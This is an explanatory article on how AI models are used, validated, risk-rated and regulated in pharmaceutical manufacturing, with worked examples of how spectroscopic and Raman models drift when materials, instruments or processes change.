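# Safety, security and robustness of AI models in pharmaceutical manufacturing

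## How AI models are used in making medicines, and what assurance means

Drug manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to measure and inspect their products, control production and, lately, help write the records for each batch. Most of these systems are trained models, which are mathematical functions whose parameters a computer has fitted to examples, such as thousands of photographs of intact and cracked vials, so that they give useful answers about new cases. A model can fail without any outward sign if a raw material changes, an instrument ages or someone tampers with the data. Work on the safety, security and robustness of AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing covers how these failures happen and what evidence a company needs both before and while it relies on a model.

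All of this is governed by good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making and testing medicines so that each batch has the required quality. GMP long predates AI in factories and already specifies who may approve what.

### How a medicine is made and released

To make tablets, workers weigh out the drug and the inactive ingredients, blend the powders, often turn the blend into granules and dry them, then press the tablets and pack them. Each run produces a batch, which the company accepts or rejects as a whole. For injectable medicines, machines instead fill vials with a sterile liquid, and many biological drugs start with living cells in a tank.

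Before a medicine can be sold, the manufacturer and the regulator must agree on a specification for the finished product. *Specifications* (2000), the international guideline published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), defines a specification as a list of tests, the analytical procedures for them and the acceptance criteria. For a tablet, one criterion might require between 95% and 105% of the labelled amount of drug. The manufacturer proposes and justifies each limit, and the regulator approves it.

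Staff also test the material while they are making it. The US rules (eCFR, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, 1978) list tablet weight and adequacy of mixing among these in-process controls. Some controls only help operators adjust the machines, but EMA lets others count towards the specification if the in-process limit is at least as tight as the release limit and the company has shown that the result does not change by the time the product is finished. A model that takes measurements on the production line can therefore replace a laboratory test.

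Before release, the laboratory checks each batch against its specification, including the identity and strength of every active ingredient. These tests usually destroy the sample, so the laboratory can test only a small part of the batch. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets out of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were bad, a random sample of 100 would contain no bad tablets about nine times in ten (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). This is why GMP emphasizes controlling the process, and why an error in a model that helps control the process matters even when a laboratory test follows.

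The company's quality unit, which has authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches, carries out the last step. Under the eCFR text, it reviews all production and control records before a batch leaves. The company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including in other batches that may share the problem. In the European Union, a named professional called the Qualified Person certifies every batch. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) divides release into checking the manufacture and testing, certifying the batch, and moving it to saleable stock. It also recognises that the Qualified Person has to rely on the company's quality system for much of this. If a model produced some of the figures in the batch records, the Qualified Person is also relying on that model.

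### Four uses

Blending is a typical use of a spectroscopic model, which estimates composition or another property from how a material absorbs or scatters light. A probe in the blender wall shines near-infrared light on the moving powder and records how much returns at each of several hundred wavelengths. The drug and the fillers absorb in overlapping regions, so nobody can read the drug content off the curve by eye. The model estimates it from the curve, for example as 10.0% by weight, and the operator or a control program stops the blender once successive estimates settle near the target. If the true figure is 9.0%, every tablet contains a tenth less drug than it should. Laboratory testing should catch an error of that size. It is much less likely to catch a blend that stopped too early and left a few badly mixed pockets, because few tablets are then bad. FDA's example of a defect that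 may lead to a recall is too little active ingredient.

AI models can inspect filled vials for defects. The model uses several images of each vial to classify it as accept or reject, and the machine immediately lets it pass or ejects it. EMA's *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024), the agency's account of a meeting with industry in October 2023, describes a Roche robot with a series of arms and six camera stations, in which deep neural networks (models with many layers of adjustable parameters) can analyse the images. The equipment vendor develops the algorithm, and Roche then checks it on test kits of containers that its experts have examined repeatedly. Manufacturers are interested partly for economic reasons. According to IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a paper from the international federation of drug makers, older inspection software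 often rejects many good units, which people then have to inspect again. False rejections waste product, while accepting a defective vial can put a glass particle into a patient's vein or let through a cracked vial that microbes can enter.

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure from others that are easier to measure. In a bioreactor, the tank where living cells make a biological drug, it might use temperature, acidity, dissolved oxygen and the amount of feed added so far to continuously estimate how much sugar the cells have left. A control program uses the estimate to adjust the feed pump without a person approving each change. If a film builds up on the oxygen probe and makes the estimate too low, the pump will overfeed the cells, which may then make a slightly different protein that works less well or provokes an immune reaction. Purification may not remove this protein,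 and the final tests will detect it only if the specification includes a test that can distinguish it from the intended one.

At the same 2023 meeting, the Austrian research centre RCPE presented two soft sensors on an industrial line that runs continuously from powder to tablet. One calculated the moisture left in the granules from the physics of the dryer, and the other used machine learning to predict how fast the finished tablets would dissolve. RCPE deliberately disturbed the line and, according to EMA, saw less waste and better resistance to the disturbances than under the line's standard controls.

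The remaining use is drafting documents such as investigation reports, trend summaries and procedures. A language model, which generates text in response to an instruction, writes the draft from batch data, laboratory results and operators' notes. A trained person then reads, corrects and signs it. Errors in the draft can harm patients indirectly. For example, a filling line might stop for forty minutes with open vials on it, and the draft report might leave out how long the stop lasted. If the reviewer misses the omission and signs, a batch that needed investigation goes on sale. Reviewers can miss such errors because of what IFPMA calls automation bias, the readiness to accept a machine's output without a thorough check. Tina Kiang of the FDA told a conference that "decisions are made by people" and that the quality unit controls how a company uses a model's output, as reported in *FDA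 official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency has already acted on this point in an April 2026 warning letter, which National Law Review discusses in *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026).

### How widely drug factories use AI

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the AI models used in making medicines. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) has the best public evidence, a list of uses that companies raised with European regulators from 2023 to 2025. Its manufacturing entries include automated visual inspection, prediction of maintenance needs, and process models, some of them "digital twins" that simulate a whole process or one step of it. Another entry is a vision system that counts the tiny beads on which cells grow and estimates how many have cells growing on them. The 2025 additions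 include models that predict a product's stability without long-term stability data, and sterile-area robots that use deep learning to recognise objects.

The list is limited evidence of adoption. EMA does not present it as comprehensive, most entries do not name the tool, and a company that discusses a project with a regulator may be years from using it. One entry covers AI that companies have "used or explored" in manufacturing and supply, which is too vague to show whether the AI is in use.

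The change is recent. At the October 2023 meeting, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering presented a 2022 survey with more than 400 responses from 57 countries, in which most companies were only beginning to digitalise their work. Roche expected its inspection robot to reach factories within one or two years. AstraZeneca was still aiming for a proof of concept for a camera system that counts microbial colonies on agar plates, the dishes of nutrient jelly used to check clean rooms for microbes.

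In 2026 IFPMA referred to "most current manufacturing applications", which implies that a fair number exist, though the same paper describes the field as emerging. *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025), from the European industry federation EFPIA, contains four detailed case studies, none of them from a factory. Contract manufacturers, which make drugs for other companies, have also adopted AI. *AI and the digitalisation of pharma manufacturing* (Tyer, 2026) gathers accounts from executives at Thermo Fisher, Fujifilm and Recipharm. Some large companies therefore use AI, but the share of factories or batches that depend on it is unknown.

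According to IFPMA, most current applications use "locked" algorithms. These are static models whose parameters are fixed before use and change only when the model is replaced. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use, so it fits much less easily into rules that assume a company runs the same model it tested.

### Safety, robustness and security

Safety, robustness and security mean different things for a factory model, though people often use the words interchangeably. Safety means that using the model does not harm patients. Robustness means that the model keeps giving correct answers when conditions vary, for instance with a new supplier, a replacement lamp or a humid week. Security means that the model and its data resist tampering and loss.

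The blend model can show how safety, security and robustness differ. Suppose its developers trained it on powder containing lactose from a single supplier. A second supplier's lactose has coarser grains, which scatter light differently, so the model's estimates for it run several per cent high. The model is therefore not robust. It is also not secure, because its file sits on a shared drive where any employee can overwrite it. But this plant uses the estimate only to decide when to take samples for the laboratory. It relies on an established laboratory measurement, the reference test, to decide whether the blend goes on to the press. A bad estimate leads to an hour of extra blending, while patient safety depends on the sampling and the reference test.

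Suppose the plant lets only two authorised people change the file, and drops the laboratory test to save time. The model is now secure but just as wrong about the new lactose as before, and without the test, its errors reach the tablets. Retraining the model on both kinds of lactose would fix this weakness, but it would not stop someone from altering the file if the plant later moved it back to the shared drive.

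Safety depends on how a model is used as much as on the model itself. IFPMA makes the same point about digital twins, whose risk differs depending on whether they are part of the system that controls a process or are used by planners to schedule production. A quality unit therefore learns little from a high accuracy figure alone.

### Assurance, and the two meanings of validation

Assurance is evidence that a model is fit for a stated use and stays fit for it. "This model rejects cracked 10 ml vials of this product on this line" is much closer to a claim that can be assured than "This model is 99% accurate", which can't be assured because it doesn't state a use. Eglovitch reports that Kiang likewise demands that companies validate a model for its context of use and keep the records for inspectors.

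The second half of the definition, that the model stays fit, follows a long-standing GMP principle. The eCFR rules allow computers and automatic equipment provided the company routinely calibrates, inspects or checks them under a written programme. EFPIA proposes much the same for AI. Its minimum controls before use include a defined purpose, documented data origins, acceptance criteria and independent validation. Once the model is in use, they include monitoring with set thresholds, periodic re-validation and criteria for retiring the model. A company may not be legally required to do all of this, because the European annex written specifically for AI is still a draft (Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*).

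Much of the evidence comes from data, which developers divide into three parts. They use training data to set the model's parameters, and validation data to choose between versions and settings, such as how suspicious an image must look before the machine rejects the vial. They keep test data apart until the end, then use them to judge the finished model. A fair estimate of the model's performance requires images that played no part in the choice. If a team tries fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best on the validation data, that score is partly due to chance and overstates how well the version performs.

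"Validation" in that sense is a step in development, and a team may repeat it many times in an afternoon. In GMP, the word means a documented demonstration that a process, test method or computer system reliably does what it should in real use. Sterilisation and laboratory methods both need this kind of validation. It also has to hold over time, and the European Commission's annex requires the Qualified Person to make sure that all manufacturing and testing processes "remain in the validated state". A data scientist can therefore correctly report that a model did well in validation even though the quality unit does not consider it validated under GMP.

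Getting good test data takes more than splitting the data three ways. Merck KGaA built a neural network for chromatography, a technique that separates a mixture so that each component appears as a peak whose area shows the amount. The company arranged its data by calendar date in a rolling window for training, validation and testing. This resembles real use better than a random shuffle does, because a model in use is trained on past data and applied to new data. Participants at the 2023 meeting also worried that a test set could be biased from the start. According to EMA, one remedy they proposed was to produce the test data only after the developers had declared the model fit for purpose.

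## Defining the task, the permitted inputs and the risk

A team can choose fair test data for a model only after writing down what the model decides and on which inputs. Skipping this step can do damage even when people check every answer. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a European company that built an AI tool to grade deviations, the departures from procedure that staff must report and investigate. The tool read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk grade, which the quality team then approved. A periodic review found that every deviation at one site had been graded medium or low. The developers had trained the model on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and graded events without them low, or medium at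 most, including some that deserved a high grade.

Each grade had looked plausible to the person who approved it. A written limit, "for use at the sterile site only", would have exposed the mistake on the first day if someone had enforced it. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before a new site can use the tool.

### Intended use and input space in the draft Annex 22

*Annex 22*, a consultation draft of a new annex on AI for the European GMP guide, would require this written statement before any acceptance test. EMA's inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates in many countries agree on common guidance. It covers trained models in critical applications, meaning uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies only to static models that give identical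 outputs for identical inputs. It would keep adaptive models, and generative ones such as language models, out of critical applications.

Clause 3.1 requires a company to describe in detail the tasks that the model will assist or automate. It also requires the company to characterise the model's input space (the full range of inputs it is meant to handle), including "all common and rare variations". The company must identify the model's limitations and any inputs that might be erroneous or biased.

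The description of a vial-inspection model might begin with its task, which is to accept or reject 10 ml clear glass vials of one product on one filling line. Common variations would include small differences in liquid level and in how each lot of glass reflects light. Rare ones might include condensation on a cold vial, or a crack that the metal cap partly hides. An erroneous input could be an image blurred by vibration. If technicians had made most of the cracked examples with a hammer, the data would be biased, because cracks that form on the line may look different. Amber glass and 20 ml vials would be outside the limits.

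The team needs to list the rare variations because randomly collected data tends to leave them out. If one vial in 2,000 carries condensation, a line that fills 300 vials a minute produces about nine of them an hour, yet a random set of 1,000 images has a 61% chance of containing none (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). With no such vials in the set, the model could score very well without the team learning how it handles condensation.

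Clause 3.2 deals with the related problem that an average can hide poor performance on some inputs. Where applicable, PIC/S would have companies divide the input space into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, material, type and severity of defect, or the model's decision to accept or reject. For example, a test might use 1,000 defective vials, of which 900 lack a stopper and 100 have a crack. A model that rejects every vial without a stopper but only 60 of the cracked ones has a sensitivity of 96%, yet it lets through 40% of the cracked vials, which nobody would notice without a separate figure for cracks. Bhandari's client would have needed a subgroup for each site.

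A broad intended use requires more testing because it covers more subgroups. A model for two lines, three vial sizes and eight types of defect has 48 combinations, and under the draft, each subgroup should also have enough test data to support the statistics. A company can reduce the work by narrowing the use, for example to one line and one vial size, but it then has to keep inputs outside that use away from the model.

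The draft makes a process expert, rather than a data scientist, responsible for the description. The expert is more likely to know, for example, that the plant switches lactose suppliers every spring or that one camera station fogs up after cleaning, even if neither appears in the training data. The company must also document and approve the description before acceptance testing starts. Otherwise, a team whose model failed on condensation could remove condensation from the description and report a pass. All of these requirements also apply to purchased models. The manufacturer must hold and review the documents even when a supplier trained and tested the model.

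Some models only advise an operator, who makes the decision. If the company has tested such a model less thoroughly for that reason, clause 3.3 requires the description to include the operator's responsibility. The company must then monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual task.

In its consultation comments, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) objected to the draft's level of detail. It argued that prescribing methods in an annex could discourage newer and better techniques, and that companies should be free to propose and justify their own approach. This objection to the clauses on intended use seems weak, because they specify what a company must know about its inputs and mostly let the company decide how to find out.

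### The FDA's seven steps

The American counterpart to this draft, FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), gives a general method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. It applies to models that produce information relevant to a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers manufacturing, including decisions that companies make themselves under the GMP rules. It excludes drug discovery, as well as operational uses, such as allocating staff, that don't affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of studies.

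FDA uses the word "credibility" for trust in a model's performance that rests on evidence and holds for a particular context of use. A company establishes it in seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will consult.
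3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing credibility in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and explain any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The fourth step takes the most work. The plan describes the model, its data, its training, and its evaluation on independent test data. It also has to address whether the test data resembles the data the model will receive in use, so the input space is considered at this step rather than at the start. FDA calls validation data "tuning data" to avoid the double meaning of "validation". The amount of detail required depends on the risk rating from the third step. FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models, while for high-risk ones it may ask for everything on its list and more, with stricter acceptance criteria. It encourages companies to discuss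 the risk rating and the plan with the agency before doing the work.

If the evidence is insufficient at the seventh step, the company can test more rigorously, add development data, put controls around the model, or try a different modelling approach. It can also bring in other evidence to rely less on the model, or revise or abandon the proposed use.

### Model risk and the fill-level camera

FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. It combines two ratings and rises with either one. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence behind the decision. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, given the severity and likelihood of harm. The company rates decision consequence without regard to the model.

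The guidance illustrates this with "Drug B", an injectable medicine in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants a camera system with an AI model to check the fill level of every vial. The question of interest is whether the vials meet the specification for fill volume. In the context of use, the model analyses images to find deviations in volume, while the laboratory independently measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release.

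FDA rates the decision consequence as high because an underfilled vial can lead to a medication error. A nurse may be unable to draw up the labelled amount, or may combine the contents of several vials to make one dose. FDA rates the model influence as low because the release decision also depends on the laboratory measurement. Together, these ratings give a medium model risk.

If the manufacturer dropped the laboratory measurement, the camera would be the only evidence of the vials' fill volume, and the consequence of releasing badly filled vials would be as high as before. FDA does not assess this case, but in its other example, from a clinical trial, a model alone decides which participants need overnight monitoring for a life-threatening reaction. FDA rates that model's influence, the consequence and the overall risk as high. By the same reasoning, the fill-level model would probably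 move from medium to high risk, even though its camera, parameters and error rate stayed the same.

The low influence rating in the original example is open to question, however. The laboratory would notice a filling machine set 5% too low but, as with the 100 tablets tested out of 2 million, it can easily miss a defect in a few units. Suppose a worn nozzle underfills 100 vials in a batch of 50,000 and the camera passes them all because its lamp has dimmed. A laboratory that measures 20 vials has only about a 4% chance of picking any of the underfilled ones (1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the camera is almost the only safeguard against this kind of defect. FDA acknowledges that rating model risk takes expertise and judgment, and a careful company would rate the influence separately for each way the filling can go wrong.

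Regulators graded process models before the current interest in AI. In 2011, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines, defined low, medium and high impact classes in a guide called *Points to Consider*. Low-impact models support development work, such as choosing a formulation. Medium-impact models, including many in-process controls, help to assure quality but are not its only indicator. A high-impact model's prediction is itself a significant indicator of product quality, for example when a spectroscopic model replaces the laboratory test of drug content. The fill-level camera would be medium impact with the laboratory check and high impact without it, which matches FDA's ratings.

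The ICH and FDA ratings can differ where the consequences are mild. The ICH classes depend on how much a model contributes to assuring quality, so a model that alone checks the shade of a tablet's coating could fall into the same class as one that alone checks the dose. FDA's separate rating for consequence would place the coating model lower. The draft Annex 22 is coarser than either, since companies first determine whether the application is critical and only then scale their effort to the risk. The fill-level camera would probably count as critical even with the laboratory check, because it directly affects which vials reach patients.

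None of these ratings covers tampering. FDA excludes cybersecurity from the scope of its guidance but advises companies to consider it when they deploy a model.

### Which rules bind today

No American or European GMP rule specific to AI is in force. In the United States, the binding rules are the general ones in parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. FDA points to section 211.22, on the quality unit's responsibilities, and section 211.68, on automatic equipment. National Law Review reports that the April 2026 warning letter rested on section 211.22(c) because the company had not reviewed documents that it used AI to create. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), an outline from a law firm, also treats AI as one more GMP control that a company must justify and defend.

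The corresponding text in the European Union is the GMP guide in EudraLex Volume 4, the Commission's collection of manufacturing rules. Its Annex 11 covers computerised systems and so applies to any model that runs on one. According to Technology Networks' *Draft Annex 11 Revision*, the annex dates from 1992 and the current version from 2011, and countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia apply it through PIC/S. For human medicines the guide is written as guidance, with "should" throughout, but EU law requires manufacturers to follow GMP and inspectors use the guide to judge whether they do. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that two regulations made the GMP requirements for veterinary medicines directly applicable law on 16 July 2026, with the stricter "shall" in place of "should" and an annex on computerised systems.

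The EU has also reformed its general medicines law. HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026) reports that the final texts appeared on 3 December 2026 and will apply from December 2028, so they do not change what a factory must do now.

### Drafts and advisory texts

Annex 22 is still a draft. The European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025, along with revisions to Annex 11 and Chapter 4 (documentation). Its *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes the revised Annex 11 as tightening the requirements on risk management, suppliers, audit trails and security. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA said in February 2026 that it expected a final document by the end of the year.

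That date has slipped a little. Under the inspectors' work plan, as summarised in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, they will send the final text to the Commission by the end of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. The content may also change. EMA scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing whether to exclude adaptive and generative models from critical applications. Companies usually get time to adapt after publication. They had a year to meet most requirements of the revised annex on sterile medicines, published in August 2022. A company that builds an inspection model now would still be sensible to write the description in clause 3.1, since under Annex 11 it is already expected to know what its computer systems are for.

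The FDA guidance is also a draft, and even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft. Regulatory Focus reports that PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group, asked FDA to define "model" and to state explicitly that the agency has no authority over AI that does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), a software vendor's guide, still described the document as a draft in October 2026.

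FDA's drug centre plans two more specific texts. In February, it added guidance on quality considerations for AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing to its list for the year (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies and AI*). In July, it added a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The centre does not have to follow its list, and it appears to have published neither text by early December 2026. If the texts do come out, they may look odd next to the earlier guidance, because on 16 November FDA began, under an executive order, to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents (FDA, 2026). The change creates no new duties for manufacturers.

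In January 2026, FDA and EMA jointly issued ten principles of good AI practice. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, a repost of FDA's notice, lists among them a clear context of use, a risk-based approach and life cycle management. The title mentions only drug development, but Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish summary, explains that the principles also cover production and are a non-binding framework. They are too general to add much for a factory that already follows either draft. The shared glossary of about 50 AI terms that the two agencies planned to publish in late 2026 may be more useful in practice, because a company that sells in both the US and the EU currently has to describe the same model in two vocabularies.

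### Whether the EU AI Act reaches factory models

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law, but its demanding duties for "high-risk" systems do not apply to most models in a medicine factory. As adopted in 2024, Article 6 classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and an outside body must assess that product's conformity. Annex I includes the laws on machinery, lifts and medical devices, but not the law on medicines. The second case is when the AI has a use listed in Annex III, which includes biometric identification, critical infrastructure and the management of workers, but not making medicines.

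A vial-inspection machine is harder to classify than a blend model. It is machinery and its failure can hurt patients, so one could argue that its model is a safety component. The model would still be high-risk only if the machine also needed an outside conformity assessment, which most machinery does not. The clearer high-risk cases have little to do with drug quality. They include software that learns to stop a robot arm before it hits a worker, and systems that score individual operators' performance.

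The high-risk duties do not apply yet in any case. IntuitionLabs gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The EU has also been amending its digital laws through the Digital Omnibus package. At the June meeting, EMA recorded that Commission staff would use the final text to work out how the package affects medicines regulation.

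## How spectroscopic models fail when materials, instruments or processes change

The draft Annex 22 would have a process expert list every common and rare variation in a model's inputs. This is hard for a spectroscopic model because almost anything that changes how a material interacts with light, even if it is unrelated to the drug, can shift the model's estimate while leaving it plausible.

### From a spectrum to a drug content

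The blender's near-infrared probe records absorption at several hundred wavelengths. A Raman probe shines a single-colour laser and records the small part of the light that returns with a different energy because it has set chemical bonds vibrating. Each type of bond changes the energy by its own amount, so the spectrum has peaks at characteristic positions. Raman is popular for bioreactors because water gives only a weak Raman signal. Near-infrared is more common for powders and tablets.

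Software then pre-processes the spectrum to remove variation that has little to do with composition. One common step, the standard normal variate, subtracts the spectrum's mean from every point and divides the result by the spectrum's standard deviation. This makes the spectra of two powders that differ only in how strongly they scatter light look much the same. Another step replaces each point with the local slope of the curve, which removes any constant offset.

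The estimate usually comes from partial least squares (PLS) regression. To build the model, a team collects spectra from perhaps a hundred samples whose drug content the laboratory has measured. Ordinary regression fails on such data because there are more wavelengths than samples, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. PLS avoids this by compressing each spectrum into a few weighted sums, called latent variables.

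The rows of a matrix X hold the calibration spectra and y holds the laboratory values, both centred on their means. PLS chooses the first set of weights, w₁, as the unit-length vector that maximises the covariance between Xw₁ and y. The solution is proportional to Xᵀy, so a wavelength gets a large weight if its signal varies a lot and correlates with the drug content. The algorithm then removes from X whatever the first latent variable, Xw₁, explains and repeats the procedure on the remainder. The team stops adding latent variables, usually at ten or fewer, when another one no longer clearly improves predictions for samples left out of the fit.

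Each latent variable is a weighted sum of the same wavelengths, so the finished model reduces to one coefficient per wavelength:

y = b₀ + b·x = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x is the pre-processed spectrum and y is now the predicted content.

### How a shift in the spectrum becomes an error

Suppose something other than the drug changes the pre-processed spectrum from x to x + d. The model then returns b₀ + b·x + b·d. The drug content has not changed, so the extra term b·d is an error.

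A made-up model with three wavelengths shows how this can let a bad blend pass. It predicts drug content as a percentage of the target, using the coefficients b₀ = 30 and b = (200, −50, −100). A blend with 93.5% of the target content has the spectrum (0.57, 0.41, 0.30). The model predicts this correctly, since 30 + 114 − 20.5 − 30 = 93.5, and the blend fails a limit of 95 to 105%.

The plant then switches to the second supplier's coarser lactose. Light travels further into this powder before it scatters back, so the powder absorbs slightly more at every wavelength. If absorbance shifts by d = (0.030, 0.024, 0.024), the prediction rises by b·d = 6.0 − 1.2 − 2.4 = 2.4 percentage points. The same underdosed blend now reads 95.9% and passes. A good blend at 103% would read 105.4% and fail.

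A larger shift can cause a smaller error. The shift (0.02, 0.04, 0.02) is slightly bigger overall, but it adds 4.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 because the effects at the three wavelengths cancel. *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance* (Qin, 2026) tested this problem by adding noise, distorting baselines and shifting peaks in three public Raman datasets, including one where PLS was used to measure sugars. It compared twelve measures of spectral damage with mean squared error, the usual measure. None predicted the loss of accuracy better than mean squared error in all three tasks, and the useful measures differed between models fitted to the original spectra and models refitted to the altered ones. A technician who sees that a new lamp has changed the spectrum only slightly therefore can't conclude that the estimates are still good.

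### Input drift and concept drift

Input drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives. In a humid summer, for example, granules may leave the dryer wetter than in winter, so their spectra show more water. The model's predictions may still be accurate if its calibration samples included granules this wet.

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. The lactose example involves both kinds of drift, because the spectra look different and a spectrum that used to correspond to 95.9% now corresponds to 93.5%.

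Concept drift is harder to notice when the inputs still look normal. It can arise when a plant changes its cells, as a study from the drug company Takeda shows. In *Rapid development of a transferable Raman model using high‐throughput cell culture*, Umprecht, Uth and colleagues (2026) built a PLS model to estimate the antibody concentration in cultures of Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug makers commonly use to produce antibodies. They trained it on three runs with one cell line, then tested it on a fourth run with that line and on two runs with a second line that made a different antibody. The typical error was 7.2% of the measured range for the first line and 23.9% for the second, where the model mostly underestimated the concentration.

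The model had learned to rely on lactate, a by-product of the cells' metabolism. In the first cell line, the cells switched from producing lactate to consuming it around day 5, just as antibody began to accumulate, so lactate fell as antibody rose, with a correlation of −0.86. PLS is based only on covariance, so the model could use lactate as a proxy for antibody. The team examined one version of the model and found a strong negative coefficient at a lactate peak and no positive coefficients that matched the antibody. In the second cell line, the switch came around day 7, and the correlation was only −0.61.

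Models for glucose and lactate, built on the same cultures, had errors below 5% for the new line. Both substances have fairly strong Raman peaks of their own, so these models had less need of a proxy. Statistics that flag unfamiliar spectra might not have detected the antibody error, because a culture with a late lactate switch can produce spectra that are individually ordinary.

### Materials, moisture and instruments

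Changes of supplier are a particular concern on production lines that run continuously for years. In *Process Control of Drug Product Continuous Manufacturing Operations*, Medendorp, Shapally and colleagues (2020) describe a line at Vertex that makes tablets containing two drugs. They warn that a near-infrared model of composition may also respond to particle size, so a new supplier's excipient (inactive ingredient) could produce a false drug reading. They don't measure this error, so the 2.4 points in the invented example may not be typical. They found that near-infrared readings varied more within and between batches than results from a method based on weighing, which they attribute to near-infrared's greater sensitivity to materials and process conditions.

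Moisture interferes with near-infrared measurements because water absorbs strongly in bands that overlap with those of many drugs and fillers. Warming weakens the bonds between water molecules and shifts the water bands, so a model calibrated on cool powder may give wrong results for powder straight from the dryer.

Instruments also change while the material stays the same. An ageing lamp gives less light and a different mix of wavelengths, and powder can stick to the blender window that the probe measures through, adding its own absorption. Technicians can correct for much of the lamp's ageing by regularly scanning a white standard. If they scan it away from the blender, though, the correction doesn't account for powder on the window.

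In *Testing the Limits of a Portable NIR Spectrometer*, Casian, Gavan and colleagues (2021) examined a change from a benchtop instrument to a portable one. They prepared 31 powder mixtures of ibuprofen, paracetamol, caffeine and five excipients, and calibrated the portable spectrometer on samples they had earlier used with the benchtop one. The benchtop method had met limits of ±5% for ibuprofen and paracetamol and ±10% for caffeine, but the portable one met only ±10% for all three. Each instrument had its own calibration, so part of the loss of accuracy came from the portable hardware and from measuring reflected rather than transmitted light. Correcting an old model for a new instrument can't remove this kind of loss, because the new instrument doesn't record the missing information.

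The same team then attached the portable device to a rotating blender. In the raw spectra, the difference between still and moving powder obscured the differences in composition. In one blending run, a model calibrated on still powder underestimated ibuprofen at first and overestimated paracetamol, but gave the best results for caffeine. The caffeine readings still fluctuated after 1,000 rotations because the blender had not distributed the caffeine evenly. This looked like a fault in the model until the laboratory found the same variation.

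Merck & Co.'s *Implementation of a fully integrated CM direct compression and coating process* reports that near-infrared models on a commercial continuous line were robust to operating conditions. But the batches ran under normal conditions, and the company still needed procedures for upgrading the models.

### Moving a bioreactor model to a new scale or process

Companies usually develop a cell-culture process in small vessels and then move it to larger ones. A Raman soft sensor has to work in the larger vessels too to be of much use in production, but the move often involves a different probe and instrument as well as a larger volume.

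*Variable-specific preprocessing enables cross-scale transferable Raman models from high-throughput bioreactor data* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes models for eight quantities, calibrated on 23 cultures in 250 ml vessels. Internal checks on these cultures gave errors of 3.4% to 8.1% of the measured range. The team then applied the models to five cultures in 5-litre bioreactors with a different Raman system. The errors for glucose, lactate and the density of living cells stayed between 5.3% and 6.6%, but those for the other five quantities rose to between 10.7% and 18.0%. These five have weak or indirect signals that overlap with those of the culture medium. Scale and instrument changed together, so the experiment can't show which increased the errors more.

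Glucose models can also fail when the process changes more substantially. In *Innovative methodology for flexible monitoring of various bioprocesses*, Schini, El Radi and colleagues (2026) applied models from eight cultures at Merck KGaA (a separate company from Merck & Co.) to a process with a different cell line, medium, feed, Raman instrument and measuring time. Glucose estimates were off by about 50% of the highest measured value. In the Takeda and GC Biopharma studies (the latter by Han's team), glucose errors were about 5% of the range. These percentages are comparable because glucose fell close to zero in these cultures, so the range was nearly equal to the highest value. The most likely explanation for the larger errors is that Merck KGaA changed much more at once.

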